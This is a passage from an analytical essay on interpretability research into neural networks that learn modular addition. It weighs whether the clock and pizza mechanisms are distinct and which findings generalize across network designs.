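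These percentages depend on which attention rates and widths the researchers sampled, so they don't describe modular-addition networks in general. They also depend on a strict threshold, which a network might miss even if it partly relies on circles. Some of the non-circular networks with little attention also had the high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance typical of the pizza mechanism. So failing the test doesn't prove that a network uses a third mechanism.

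Some networks look different from both clocks and pizzas. Zhong and colleagues trained several simple networks with no attention at all. Those that added the two embeddings together tended to resemble pizzas, at least when they had enough layers. A one-layer network that instead joined the two embeddings into one longer list was more likely to be non-circular. It also had a very high distance irrelevance, like a clock, although it had no attention to multiply with. When such a network did have circles, isolating them produced a pattern similar but not identical to the clock's. Zhong and colleagues left these networks, along with the lines and the looping curves, for future study, so they gave no detailed account of how about two thirds of their one-layer transformers, and roughly nine in ten of the deeper ones, add two numbers.

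## Are the clock and the pizza two mechanisms or one?

Kim's objection applies only to kinds whose members work in relevantly different ways. If the clock and the pizza are one mechanism, the networks that use them are more like emeralds than jade, and researchers can generalize from one network to another as usual.

Two papers from 2025 argue for versions of this conclusion. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues claim that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which the clock and the pizza implement differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group that includes McCracken and all four co-authors, claim that the clock does not arise in practice. Kim could accept that the clock and the pizza implement one algorithm and still count two mechanisms. But if the clock does not arise, his objection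 loses its best example among these networks.

### Adding by remainders

The proposed algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, and we want to add 50 and 51. These numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so their sum leaves 3. They leave 11 and 12 when divided by 13. Those remainders add up to 23, which is 10 more than 13, so the sum leaves 10.

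The numbers that leave 3 on division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Those that leave 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Because 7 and 13 have no common factor, the theorem guarantees that exactly one number from 0 to 90 is on both lists. It is 10, which is the right answer, since 50 + 51 = 101 = 91 + 10. (The main text of the paper misprints the 13 as a 3 when it introduces these two lists, but an appendix has it right.)

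Each list is a coset, a set of all the numbers that leave the same remainder. A wave can pick out a coset. With modulus 91, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so it has the same height at 10, 23, 36 and the rest of their coset. A hidden unit whose input follows this wave responds equally to every number in that coset.

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. But often only one of the frequencies a network learned matched exact cosets. The exact theorem also doesn't help with 59 or 113, the moduli in the earlier studies, because both are prime.

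### Approximate cosets

One of the circles in Model A, the published pizza network, has frequency 17 with modulus 59. If we move 7 numbers along, the wave goes through two full turns and 1/59 of another, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. So 0, 7, 14 and 21 sit in a row on this circle, each 6.1° from the next. If we start from any number and take a few steps of 7 in either direction, we get an approximate coset, whose members have nearly the same height on the wave.

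We can also list all 59 numbers in steps of 7, so that the wave of frequency 17 rises and falls just once. McCracken and colleagues call this remapping and use it to compare hidden units with different frequencies. They remapped one unit from Model A, one from Model B (the published clock) and one from a network without attention, and all three showed the same single wave.

They assume that the input to a hidden unit has the form

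cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are phases, which determine the values of a and b at which the two waves peak. They call such a unit a simple neuron. It adds a wave in a to a wave in b and does not multiply them.

Their Theorem 4.4 states that a simple neuron in the first layer responds on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Suppose a unit of frequency 17 peaks at a = 10 and b = 20, and supports the answer 30 most strongly. Inputs of 17 and 34 are one and two steps of 7 from those peaks, so the unit's input is still 1.97 out of a possible 2. Their sum, 51, is three steps of 7 from 30, and the unit supports it 95 per cent as strongly as it supports 30. The unit also supports several wrong answers nearby on the circle, but units with other frequencies have different step sizes and so support different sets of numbers. Only the right answer gets strong support at every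 frequency, much as only 10 was on both lists.

To test the assumption, McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced the input of every hidden unit with the formula that fitted it best. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept their full accuracy. For networks without attention, much of the range passed, even with four layers. The same was true for transformers, but simple neurons fitted only the first layer well. Fitting later layers also required waves in a + b, which are characteristic of the clock.

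### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the same formula to work out what information a whole group of hidden units receives. Consider all the units in the first layer that share a frequency, and suppose that each has equal phases, φ = ψ. Then, by the trigonometric identity for the cosine of a sum,

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

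The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b. So these units depend on a and b only through their midpoint, as in the pizza mechanism. The midpoints for all pairs of numbers fill a disc.

If the two phases vary independently, the units need all four coordinates cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give one point on each of two circles, and the set of all such pairs is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. By Theorem 4.1 in the paper, under some assumptions about how the phases vary, a group of simple neurons almost surely produces either the disc or the torus. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b turns the torus into the disc.

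The clock produces neither, because it requires a point with coordinates cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), and adding a wave in a to a wave in b cannot give those coordinates. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that their experiments overwhelmingly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of simple neurons, which rules out the multiplication that a clock requires. It also draws a sharper line between disc and torus than the data support. If the phases are only nearly equal, the theorem assigns the units to the torus, even though that torus would be almost flat. So whether a trained transformer has a disc is partly a matter of degree.

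The most direct evidence comes from Models A and B, which the researchers downloaded themselves. They took one group of hidden units from each model and looked for the directions in which the units' inputs varied most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, as they did in a network that added the two embeddings. In a network that joined the embeddings into a longer list, four directions accounted for about 25 per cent each, as we would expect of a torus. The units in Model B also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza.

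This is awkward for the original account of Model B, but it doesn't explain why Models A and B had such different distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity. An appendix partly explains the difference. In transformers with learned attention, some first-layer units combine a simple neuron with a second term that depends on a + b. The attention layer therefore does some multiplication, though not enough to turn every unit into a clock unit.

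In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues claim more cautiously that both kinds of transformer contain pizza units in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. This fits the evidence better than denying that clocks occur, because the experiments count only against a network whose first hidden layer already works mainly from the sum of the angles.

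### Comparing hundreds of networks

Two published networks might be unusual, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained many new ones with modulus 59 and one hidden layer. They used four designs: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, networks that add the embeddings, and networks that join them. The main text gives the total as 703 networks, but an appendix gives 703 for each design, which would make 2,812.

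For every hidden unit, they found the pair of inputs that produced the strongest response. If a unit's phases are equal, the two numbers in this pair are equal. The two numbers were always equal in the networks that added the embeddings. The transformers showed some spread, a little more with learned attention than with constant attention, and the networks that joined the embeddings showed much more.

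The researchers then compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. They applied it to the location of each unit's strongest response, that location's distance from the line a = b, and the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used.

| Designs compared | Location of strongest response | Distance from a = b | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
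|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Adding and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Joining and constant attention | 0.20 | 0.63 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Joining and learned attention | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Adding and joining | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column, which supports the main claim. (For the first column, the paper's table has 0.034 and a figure caption has 0.024, but the order is the same with either number.) Still, all the differences are statistically significant, and the two transformers are far apart in gradient symmetricity. The paper's table lists that difference as very strong, although the text beside it describes the transformers as very close on all the measures.

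The same appendix concludes that both transformers are "far from vector addition", while a heading in the main text says that they and the adding networks are nearly the same. These statements are based on different measurements. The main text is mostly about the first layer, where all three designs have something close to a disc. Zhong and colleagues' measures also reflect the computation between that layer and the logits. Two networks may therefore supply similar information to their hidden units but differ in how their outputs respond to a change in the input.

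The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. The researchers list only one learning rate and one weight decay for each design, whereas Zhong and colleagues varied the width and the attention rate. Hundreds of networks trained with the same settings are good evidence about how networks behave under those settings, but weaker evidence about how they behave under others.

For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used topology, which describes shapes by features such as holes that survive stretching and bending. A disc is one piece with no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a hollow. They used software to count these features in networks with one, two and three layers, training 100 of each type. In the first layer, the adding networks and both transformers mostly had discs, while the joining networks had tori. In later layers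 the discs tended to become circles, and the joining networks went directly from a torus to a circle.

The software sometimes reported a disc in the logits as well. In every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole in the middle. It is unlikely to have mistaken many first-layer clocks for discs in the same way, because a clock's points lie on the edge of the circle and leave a large hole.

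### Why the earlier measurements separated them

The 2023 measures had seemed to distinguish clocks from pizzas quite well, but neither always separates transformers with learned attention from those with constant attention. In Appendix E, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity from all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, rather than from a random sample. On both measures, the adding networks were at the pizza end and the joining networks were at the clock end. Transformers with learned attention were spread widely between them, and those with constant attention were closer to the adding networks, but the two kinds of transformer overlapped.

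The joining networks have no attention to multiply with, so a clock-like score doesn't prove that a network uses a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures detect whether the two phases of a hidden unit differ. Learned attention makes it easier for the phases to differ, but the size of the difference varies between networks. A network's score also depends on how well its frequencies complement one another.

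This explains why Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks that joined the embeddings had high distance irrelevance, which was one of the puzzles they left open. Such a network can keep a and b separate, so the signal does not weaken when the numbers are opposite each other.

It also suggests dividing the networks by whether they work from a midpoint or keep both positions, since only those that work from a midpoint have trouble with opposite numbers on each circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as two routes to the same result, because both lead to a circle on which the position of a + b gives the answer. But going from two positions on circles to the position of their sum is just modular addition described geometrically, and any network that starts with circles and gets the right answers must do it somehow. If that were enough for two networks to share an algorithm,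 saying that they share one would be close to a definitional generalization. Kim could make the same objection using the torus and the disc instead of the clock and the pizza.

### Evidence from other researchers

Results from other groups matter more here because the two main papers share authors. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23. They too found that each unit learned a single frequency and that together the units covered all 11 available frequencies. The phase of each unit's output was twice that of its input, which agrees with Yip and colleagues' account of how a pizza doubles an angle.

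This supports the simple-neuron model, but it can't show whether transformers learn clocks. He and colleagues studied networks that had no attention and added the two embeddings at the start, so the hidden units had to have equal phases. Likewise, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies for the view that circular structure is a robust regularity in modular addition, but that agreement doesn't favour either side because the clock and the pizza both use circles.

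*Attacking the Representation Manifold* tests the unified account's prediction that the most efficient adversarial attacks on a network target the frequencies it uses. An adversarial attack makes a small change to a network's input, chosen to produce a wrong answer. The experiments confirmed the prediction. This shows that knowing the mechanism can be useful, but someone who believed that clocks and pizzas were separate mechanisms would have made the same prediction. Comparing attacks on different pairs of inputs would reveal more. If a network works from midpoints, a smaller change should be enough to cause a wrong answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its strongest circles.

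### Networks that did not seem circular

Many of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their test for circular embeddings. McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem too. In an appendix, they examine a network with modulus 91 whose embeddings contain circles of several frequencies. The usual way to plot embeddings is to find the directions of greatest variation and plot the embeddings along two of them at a time. If both directions come from the same frequency, the numbers lie on a circle. If one comes from frequency 35 and the other from frequency 8, the numbers lie on a looping curve, even though the network contains a circle for each frequency.

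This plausibly explains the loops, but it may not explain every network that failed the test. The test checked only for perfect waves, so two perfect waves of different frequencies would pass. Mixed directions could explain the failures, since two frequencies of similar strength are hard to separate, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

McCracken and colleagues also found units that combined several multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42, instead of being single waves. About a quarter of their runs contained some of these units. The units may not matter much, since deleting a whole group of four barely affected accuracy in the network the researchers examined most closely. Still, the researchers count them as further cases of approximate cosets, and it is unclear what they would exclude from that category.

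### A finding or a choice of level?

The definition of an approximate coset sets almost no limit on its size. With modulus 59, a wave of frequency 17 is above zero at 29 of the 59 numbers, and those 29 numbers form one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every unit that follows a wave satisfies Theorem 4.4, and say that this is why they spent most of the paper showing that units do follow waves. So the substantial discovery is that hidden units follow waves. Once we know that a unit does, learning that it responds on an approximate coset adds little.

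McCracken and colleagues found that with modulus 66, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that matched exact cosets. They call this strong evidence that networks try to behave like the Chinese remainder theorem. With modulus 91, networks without attention showed no such tendency in 100,000 runs. They call this strong evidence too, because it suggests that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime. The approximate theorem allows for both results, so it predicts neither. Someone who had studied only modulus 66 might well have made the wrong prediction about 91.

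The theory still excludes some networks, such as one that memorized every sum, and a separate theorem about combining waves correctly predicts that the number of frequencies will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. But that prediction depends on how the network combines its circles, not on how it adds numbers on each one.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all of one point's neighbours before moving further out. Programmers can implement it with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may look quite different. The comparison is reasonable, but in making it they concede that implementations differ. Someone who wants to know which program will run out of memory first needs to look at the data structures.

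The paper also refers to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physical parts carry out the steps. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their abstract algorithm at the first level. If that is right, the clock and the pizza can share the algorithm and still solve the problem differently. Shapiro would ask whether the remaining differences matter to how the networks add, and the trouble with opposite numbers suggests that at least one does.

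Some apparent differences between mechanisms come only from how we describe them. Researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, calls this contrast "a basis artifact, not an algorithmic difference". Multiplication becomes addition if we label numbers by exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Neither this relabelling nor remapping by frequency loses information about what the network does. But describing the clock and the pizza as the same algorithm leaves out how each of them gets from two positions on a circle to their sum.

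### The same dispute about reordering lists

A similar disagreement has arisen over group multiplication, which includes modular addition as a special case. A group is a set of operations, any two of which combine to give an operation in the set, subject to a few rules. For example, the ways of reordering a list form a group, because reordering a list twice has the same result as some single reordering.

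In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks trained on such tasks represent each operation by a matrix, a grid of numbers, and then multiply the matrices. This extends the clock's method, since a matrix can describe a rotation. In 2024 Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained to combine reorderings and found that the networks used cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the earlier proposal and supports their own, though they have a stake in the outcome. Wilson Wu and colleagues also sought a unified account of these networks in 2024.

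It can be hard to distinguish a network that multiplies matrices from one that tracks cosets. Every reordering consists of either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the even and odd reorderings form two cosets. Combining an even reordering with an odd one always gives an odd one. We can also represent even as +1 and odd as −1, treat these numbers as 1×1 matrices, and multiply them, which is the same step as tracking the cosets. The two can differ when the matrices are larger, since a network might track a reordering's coset without computing the full matrix product.

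McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Their evidence comes from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' work on groups of reorderings. They describe these as the two extremes of how much structure a group can have, and say that the lack of tests on the groups in between is a core limitation. Every finite group is contained in some group of reorderings, but this doesn't determine what a network trained only on the smaller group will learn.

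## Which findings carry over from one modular-addition network to another?

Kim imagined examining millions of pieces of jade and then learning from the records that every one was jadeite. Researchers who study modular addition had a similar surprise in 2025, when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that Model B, which had been published as a clock, worked mainly from midpoints in its first hidden layer. They did not re-examine the five transformers that Nanda and colleagues had interpreted as clocks, but those transformers had the same kind of attention as Model B, so that interpretation is now less certain.

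The main network of Nanda and colleagues had five frequencies, performed at chance without them and generalized late, whether or not it was a clock. Doubt about whether it was a clock extends to the claim that attention did the multiplying, and to predictions that depend on that claim, such as that transformers with learned attention have no trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. It also affects anyone who tried to be careful by making claims only about clocks, because they would no longer know which networks those claims covered.

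We can avoid relying on the labels by asking of each finding whether it survived in networks of other designs.

| Finding | First networks | Later tests | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units follow waves | Nanda and colleagues: transformers, modulus 113 | McCracken and colleagues: several designs, up to four layers; He and colleagues: no attention, modulus 23 | Yes, most clearly in the first layer |
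| A handful of frequencies | Nanda and colleagues: three to five | McCracken and colleagues: moduli up to 4,999 | Yes, except with one hidden layer and no trained embedding |
| Logits depend on a − b | Zhong and colleagues: strongly in Model A, weakly in Model B | Yip and colleagues; Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Within one frequency, in most designs; often not in the total |
| Damaged networks fail on nearly opposite numbers | Zhong and colleagues: Model A but not Model B | Only indirect evidence | Unsettled |
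| Removing circles causes errors | Nanda and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues | McCracken and colleagues: one network, modulus 91 | Depends on how many circles are left |
| Delayed generalization | Nanda and colleagues | He and colleagues | Yes, when training omits some pairs and uses weight decay |

### Waves in the hidden units

Researchers have found hidden units that follow waves in almost every kind of network they have examined. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks with modulus 59 for each of three designs and four widths, from 512 to 16,384 hidden units. In the narrower networks, some units mixed a second, weaker wave with their main one. Such mixing became rarer as the networks got wider, so a single wave described the units better.

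He and colleagues found single waves in networks trained on all 529 pairs for modulus 23. With no new pairs left to solve, such a network could answer every pair correctly by memorizing the answers. The waves can therefore appear even when a network doesn't need to generalize to unseen sums.

The same researchers also replaced ReLU with other functions after training. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power and the exponential. With plain x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The functions that work all have an even part, which treats x and −x alike. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|. Because the units' phases are spread evenly round the circle, the x halves cancel, and the network computes the sum from the |x| halves.

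All this evidence comes from trained networks. A programmer could build by hand a network that looks up each of the 3,481 sums for modulus 59, and it would solve modular addition without using waves.

### How many frequencies?

Suppose a network uses m frequencies with equal strength and scores each candidate answer by adding up m cosines, one per frequency. The right answer scores m, because each of its cosines is 1. The margin is the gap between this score and the highest score of any wrong answer. Each frequency places the candidates around a circle, and the margin is small only if some wrong answer lies near the right one on every circle. Each extra circle rules out a similar proportion of the remaining candidates, so the number of circles needed to keep the margin large should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, n.

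Theorem 4.7 of McCracken and colleagues makes this precise. If a network picks its frequencies at random, the margin will exceed δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4.65 for n = 59, so five frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 5 and, with at least 90 per cent probability, every wrong answer scores less than 4.5. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about 1.9 to the right-hand side, so for n = 590 it is 6.53 and seven frequencies are enough.

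The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, and McCracken and colleagues call it a heuristic. They also say it is unclear which values of δ and ρ describe real networks. With δ at about 0.156 and ρ at 0.5, the condition becomes m > ln n. For moduli 89 and 91, ln n is about 4.5, which agrees with the number they found. But other values of δ and ρ would have given different numbers, so the logarithmic growth is a better test of the theorem than any single count.

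The theorem gives a sufficient number, but networks can work with fewer. Model A had only three main circles for modulus 59. One reason may be that the frequencies in trained networks aren't random. In a sample of 100,000 networks with modulus 91, those that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have also learned 1 or 4. Frequencies related by doubling tend to favour some of the same wrong answers, so a set without such relations is better at ruling out wrong answers.

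To test the growth, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with constant and with learned attention on moduli from 7 to 4,013, and networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. A logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies closely in all three designs. But the researchers changed the training settings along with the modulus, which weakens the test. For the networks without attention, they lowered weight decay from 0.005 for the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 for the largest. They also report that wider and deeper networks tend to learn fewer frequencies, for reasons they do not fully understand. So we can expect another network of one of these designs to learn a handful of frequencies, but we can't say exactly how many.

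One design does not follow this pattern. Instead of using a trained embedding, a network can receive each number as a one-hot list, which has a 1 in the place for that number and 0 everywhere else. When McCracken and colleagues gave one-hot lists to networks with a single hidden layer, the networks learned all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Andrey Gromov in 2023 and Depen Morwani and colleagues in 2024 had already found this. McCracken and colleagues showed that adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They used 1,024 hidden units per layer and the same learning rate and weight decay throughout, so this comparison is cleaner than the one across moduli. They write of the change that "we don't know why it occurs".

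For n = 590, someone who had studied only the one-hot networks would expect about 295 frequencies, but by the theorem, seven are enough. This difference does not depend on whether a network is a clock or a pizza. The one-hot networks of He and colleagues work from midpoints, as a pizza does, but they learn all 11 frequencies for modulus 23. Transformers with constant attention also work from midpoints, yet they learn only a few frequencies. Transformers with learned attention, the supposed clocks, follow the same logarithmic pattern as the pizzas. A researcher who sorted networks by how they add on each circle would therefore group them wrongly for predicting how many frequencies they learn. Sorting them by design would work better, and she could do that without analyzing their internal workings.

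### The distance between the two inputs

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked in the hidden units for the pizza algorithm's dependence on the distance between a and b. They added up the responses of all the units that shared a frequency. In Model A, Model B and a network that adds the embeddings, the total was largest when a and b were equal and fell as they moved apart. In a network that joins the embeddings end to end, the total was nearly the same for every pair. So the dependence on distance carries over from Model A to Model B, at least within one frequency, but not to networks that join the embeddings this way.

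It may disappear again when a network combines its frequencies. He and colleagues worked this out for an idealized network that uses squares instead of ReLU, has the same number of units for every frequency and spreads their phases evenly. Each unit's contribution contains the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), which depends on the distance between the inputs. But when we add up all the units, the score of a candidate c is proportional to

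−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b]),

where p is the modulus and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p, and 0 if not.

For 5 + 9 with modulus 23, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5. The candidates 10 and 18, which are twice 5 and twice 9, score 4.75, and the other twenty score −1. Any other pair of unequal numbers gives the same scores, however far apart they are. For equal numbers the three brackets coincide, so 7 + 7 gives 14 a score of 22. The distance between the inputs therefore has almost no effect on the right answer's score, even though it affects every unit. The pizza algorithm's weakness remains only as a mild preference for doubling one of the inputs.

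If Model B works from midpoints, we would expect it to share Model A's trouble with nearly opposite numbers, but it didn't when Zhong and colleagues damaged both networks by reducing them to one circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared undamaged networks, so their results don't explain the difference. The small amount of multiplication in Model B's attention may be enough for it to handle those pairs, but testing this would require damaging more networks.

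The effect of removing a circle should also depend on how many the network has. He and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their formula implies that their idealized network would make no errors after losing any one of its 11 circles. In the example, 14 leads 10 and 18 by 5.75, and a single circle contributes at most 1 to that lead. It leads the other candidates by 11.5, and a single circle contributes at most 4. A network with three circles has a much smaller margin for losing one.

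McCracken and colleagues did gentler damage to one network, which had no attention and used modulus 91. They multiplied the weights of one group of units at a time by random factors, and the loss stayed stable even when a typical factor changed a weight by about a quarter. This is some evidence that such networks are robust, but it comes from a single trained network, and they did not compare clocks with pizzas.

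### Learning late

Grokking, or delayed generalization, also occurs in networks quite different from the transformers of Nanda and colleagues. A network trained by He and colleagues had one hidden layer and no attention, and its training used 75 per cent of the pairs for modulus 23, with strong weight decay. It too fitted the training pairs long before it could add pairs outside the training set.

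He and colleagues divide the process into three stages. In the first, the network memorizes the training data. It starts with pairs that appear in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and its accuracy on pairs that appear in only one order drops to zero until it has learned the others. In the second stage, the weights are still growing, but weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each unit, and the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply. In the third, which begins after about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominates and slowly corrects the network's answers on the remaining unseen pairs.

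The design of this network makes its test accuracy hard to compare with that of others. Because it adds its two inputs first, it must give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. A withheld pair is therefore not new to the network if the same pair in reverse order is in the training data. When three quarters of all pairs are in the training data, roughly three quarters of the withheld pairs should have their reverse there too. A network that joins its inputs instead of adding them doesn't have this built-in symmetry, so its accuracy could rise along a different curve even if it went through the same stages.

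Grokking is also unlikely to be a general property of networks that solve modular addition. In most of their experiments, He and colleagues trained on every pair, which left no unseen pairs to generalize to, and the networks still learned to solve the task. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularization. Predicting whether a network will grok therefore requires knowing how much of the data it will train on and whether it will be regularized.

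### Longer sums

The definition of a modular-addition solver covers only sums of two numbers. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, studied sums of many numbers and found that the choice of activation function, the nonlinear step in each hidden unit, matters a great deal. They compared ReLU with sine in networks with one hidden layer, whose input counts how often each number occurs in the sum.

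A ReLU network whose hidden units have no added constants gives the same answer to 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1, although the answers should be 2 and 3. The input for the second sum is one and a half times the input for the first, so the network multiplies every logit by one and a half, and the same candidate still has the highest logit. Huang and Li prove that no such network can be right for all sums of two different lengths unless the lengths differ by a multiple of the modulus.

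A sine network with added constants needs only two hidden units to give the right answer for sums of any length. In one construction, both units add up the angles of all the numbers. The first takes the sine of the total, and the second adds 90° before taking the sine, which gives the cosine. These two values are the coordinates of the answer on the circle. Huang and Li found that trained sine networks also stayed almost perfect on sums much longer than any in training, while ReLU networks fell to chance.

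In the two-unit sine network, the addition happens inside the sine, so the hidden units produce the coordinates of a + b, as a clock does. This limits the conclusion by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the clock does not occur in practice. Even if that is true of ReLU networks, studying only those could not rule out clocks in networks with a different activation function.

### Wider margins

We would like to find a common cause, independent of mechanism, for the properties that do carry over. The oldest proposal concerns the margin by which a network scores the right answer above the wrong ones. Training rewards a wider margin, and weight decay stops the network from widening it simply by making all its weights larger. Together, they should lead the network to use its weights in the way that gives the widest margin for their size.

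McCracken and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Morwani and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer, one-hot inputs and a squaring activation instead of ReLU. In the best possible network of this kind, each unit follows a single wave, and the units together cover every frequency. This explains both the waves and the n/2 frequencies of the one-hot networks. But He and colleagues point out that the proof relies on an unusual way of measuring the size of the weights. Training also may not find the best possible network.

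He and colleagues partly close this gap. They show that while the weights are very small, reducing the standard training loss is almost the same as increasing the average margin, the difference between the right answer's logit and the average logit. So training at least starts in the right direction. The approximation fails as the weights grow.

Margins don't explain why most other designs learn so few frequencies, because by Theorem 4.7 more frequencies would give them wider margins too. A few frequencies may be good enough, but that doesn't explain why a trained embedding leads a network to use only a few when a one-hot network uses them all.

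### Competing frequencies

In February 2026, He and colleagues proposed an account of how training selects the waves. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, let α be the strength of its wave in the unit's input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is how far the output phase is from twice the input phase. Early in training, if the initial weights are small,

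dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

A frequency therefore grows fastest when D is near zero, and the stronger it gets, the faster it grows. Meanwhile, D shrinks towards zero. A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned soon outgrows the others, and the unit ends up with a single wave. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting values are the tickets.

The account also explains why their networks learn every frequency. At this stage the units do not affect one another, so the frequency that wins in one unit does not depend on which wins in the others. With 512 units and 11 frequencies, each frequency should win in about 47 units, and it is practically certain that none will be missing. In a network with only 20 units, one or two frequencies would probably be missing.

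This suggests an explanation for the exception that McCracken and colleagues could not explain, though it is a conjecture that neither group proposes. In a one-hot network with one hidden layer, every unit has its own input weights. In a network with a trained embedding, all the units read from the same embedding. Once one frequency becomes strong there, every unit can use it more easily, so the units no longer settle on frequencies independently, and a few frequencies could spread to all of them. We could test this by giving a network a random embedding that stays fixed during training. If sharing a trained embedding limits the number of frequencies, this network should learn many more. We would still have to explain why a second hidden layer has the same effect, which may be because its units share the first layer.

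He and colleagues' proofs assume one-hot inputs and mostly a squared activation instead of ReLU, so they don't cover transformers. But they don't depend on much hidden structure, and a similar competition could occur in any network whose weights start as a random mixture of waves.

### The cost of keeping answers apart

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Hu Tan and colleagues, June 2026) asks why the output weights for the different answers in these networks form a circle. An established theory called neural collapse predicts that when a network sorts things into K unrelated classes, its output weights will spread out as evenly as possible in K − 1 dimensions. For modulus 97 that would mean 96 dimensions, but a circle spans only two.

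Tan and colleagues compare the two arrangements in a simplified model with modulus 97. The circle places neighbouring answers close together, which raises the training loss by about 0.236. But its weights are much smaller by the measure that corresponds to weight decay, 13.9 compared with 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total loss, including the weight penalty, once the penalty coefficient exceeds about 0.0029.

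Tan and colleagues' analysis starts from a single circle, so it can't explain why most networks have several. A calculation not in their paper suggests that the analysis could be extended. If a network uses all 48 frequencies for modulus 97 with equal strength, its output weights have exactly the arrangement that neural collapse predicts. The paper therefore compares the two extremes, one frequency and all 48, and we can use the same model to study networks in between.

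| Circles | Extra training loss | Size of weights | Loss plus penalty, at 0.00286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 13.9 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 31.1 | 0.14 |
| 48 | 0.01 | 96.5 | 0.28 |

At the penalty where one circle and 48 circles do equally well, five circles do better than either. The calculation assumes that the five frequencies have no simple relation to one another and that the logits have a fixed scale, so the best number in a real network may differ. The calculation also implies that a weaker penalty favours more circles, which is a reason to worry about the experiment across moduli, where McCracken and colleagues lowered weight decay as the modulus rose.

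*Beyond Neural Collapse* also offers an explanation of grokking. The output weights form a circle first because they receive a strong signal from every training example. The signal to the embeddings must pass through the output weights, which confines it to the plane of that circle, and weight decay removes the parts of the embeddings that lie outside the plane. The network can add pairs it was not trained on only once the embeddings have lined up with the output weights. This part of the argument assumes that the network adds its two embeddings, so it applies more directly to pizzas than to clocks.

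The comparison of output weights does not make this assumption, so it may identify a cause that operates whatever mechanism the network uses. But it doesn't depend on the arithmetic either. A network that sorted photographs into 97 dog breeds would get the same reduction in output weights by putting the breeds on a circle. The arithmetic matters for the order of the answers on the circle, because 14 has to be one step of addition from 15, and dog breeds have no comparable relation to determine their order.

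## Is "in-context learner" a kind that supports induction?

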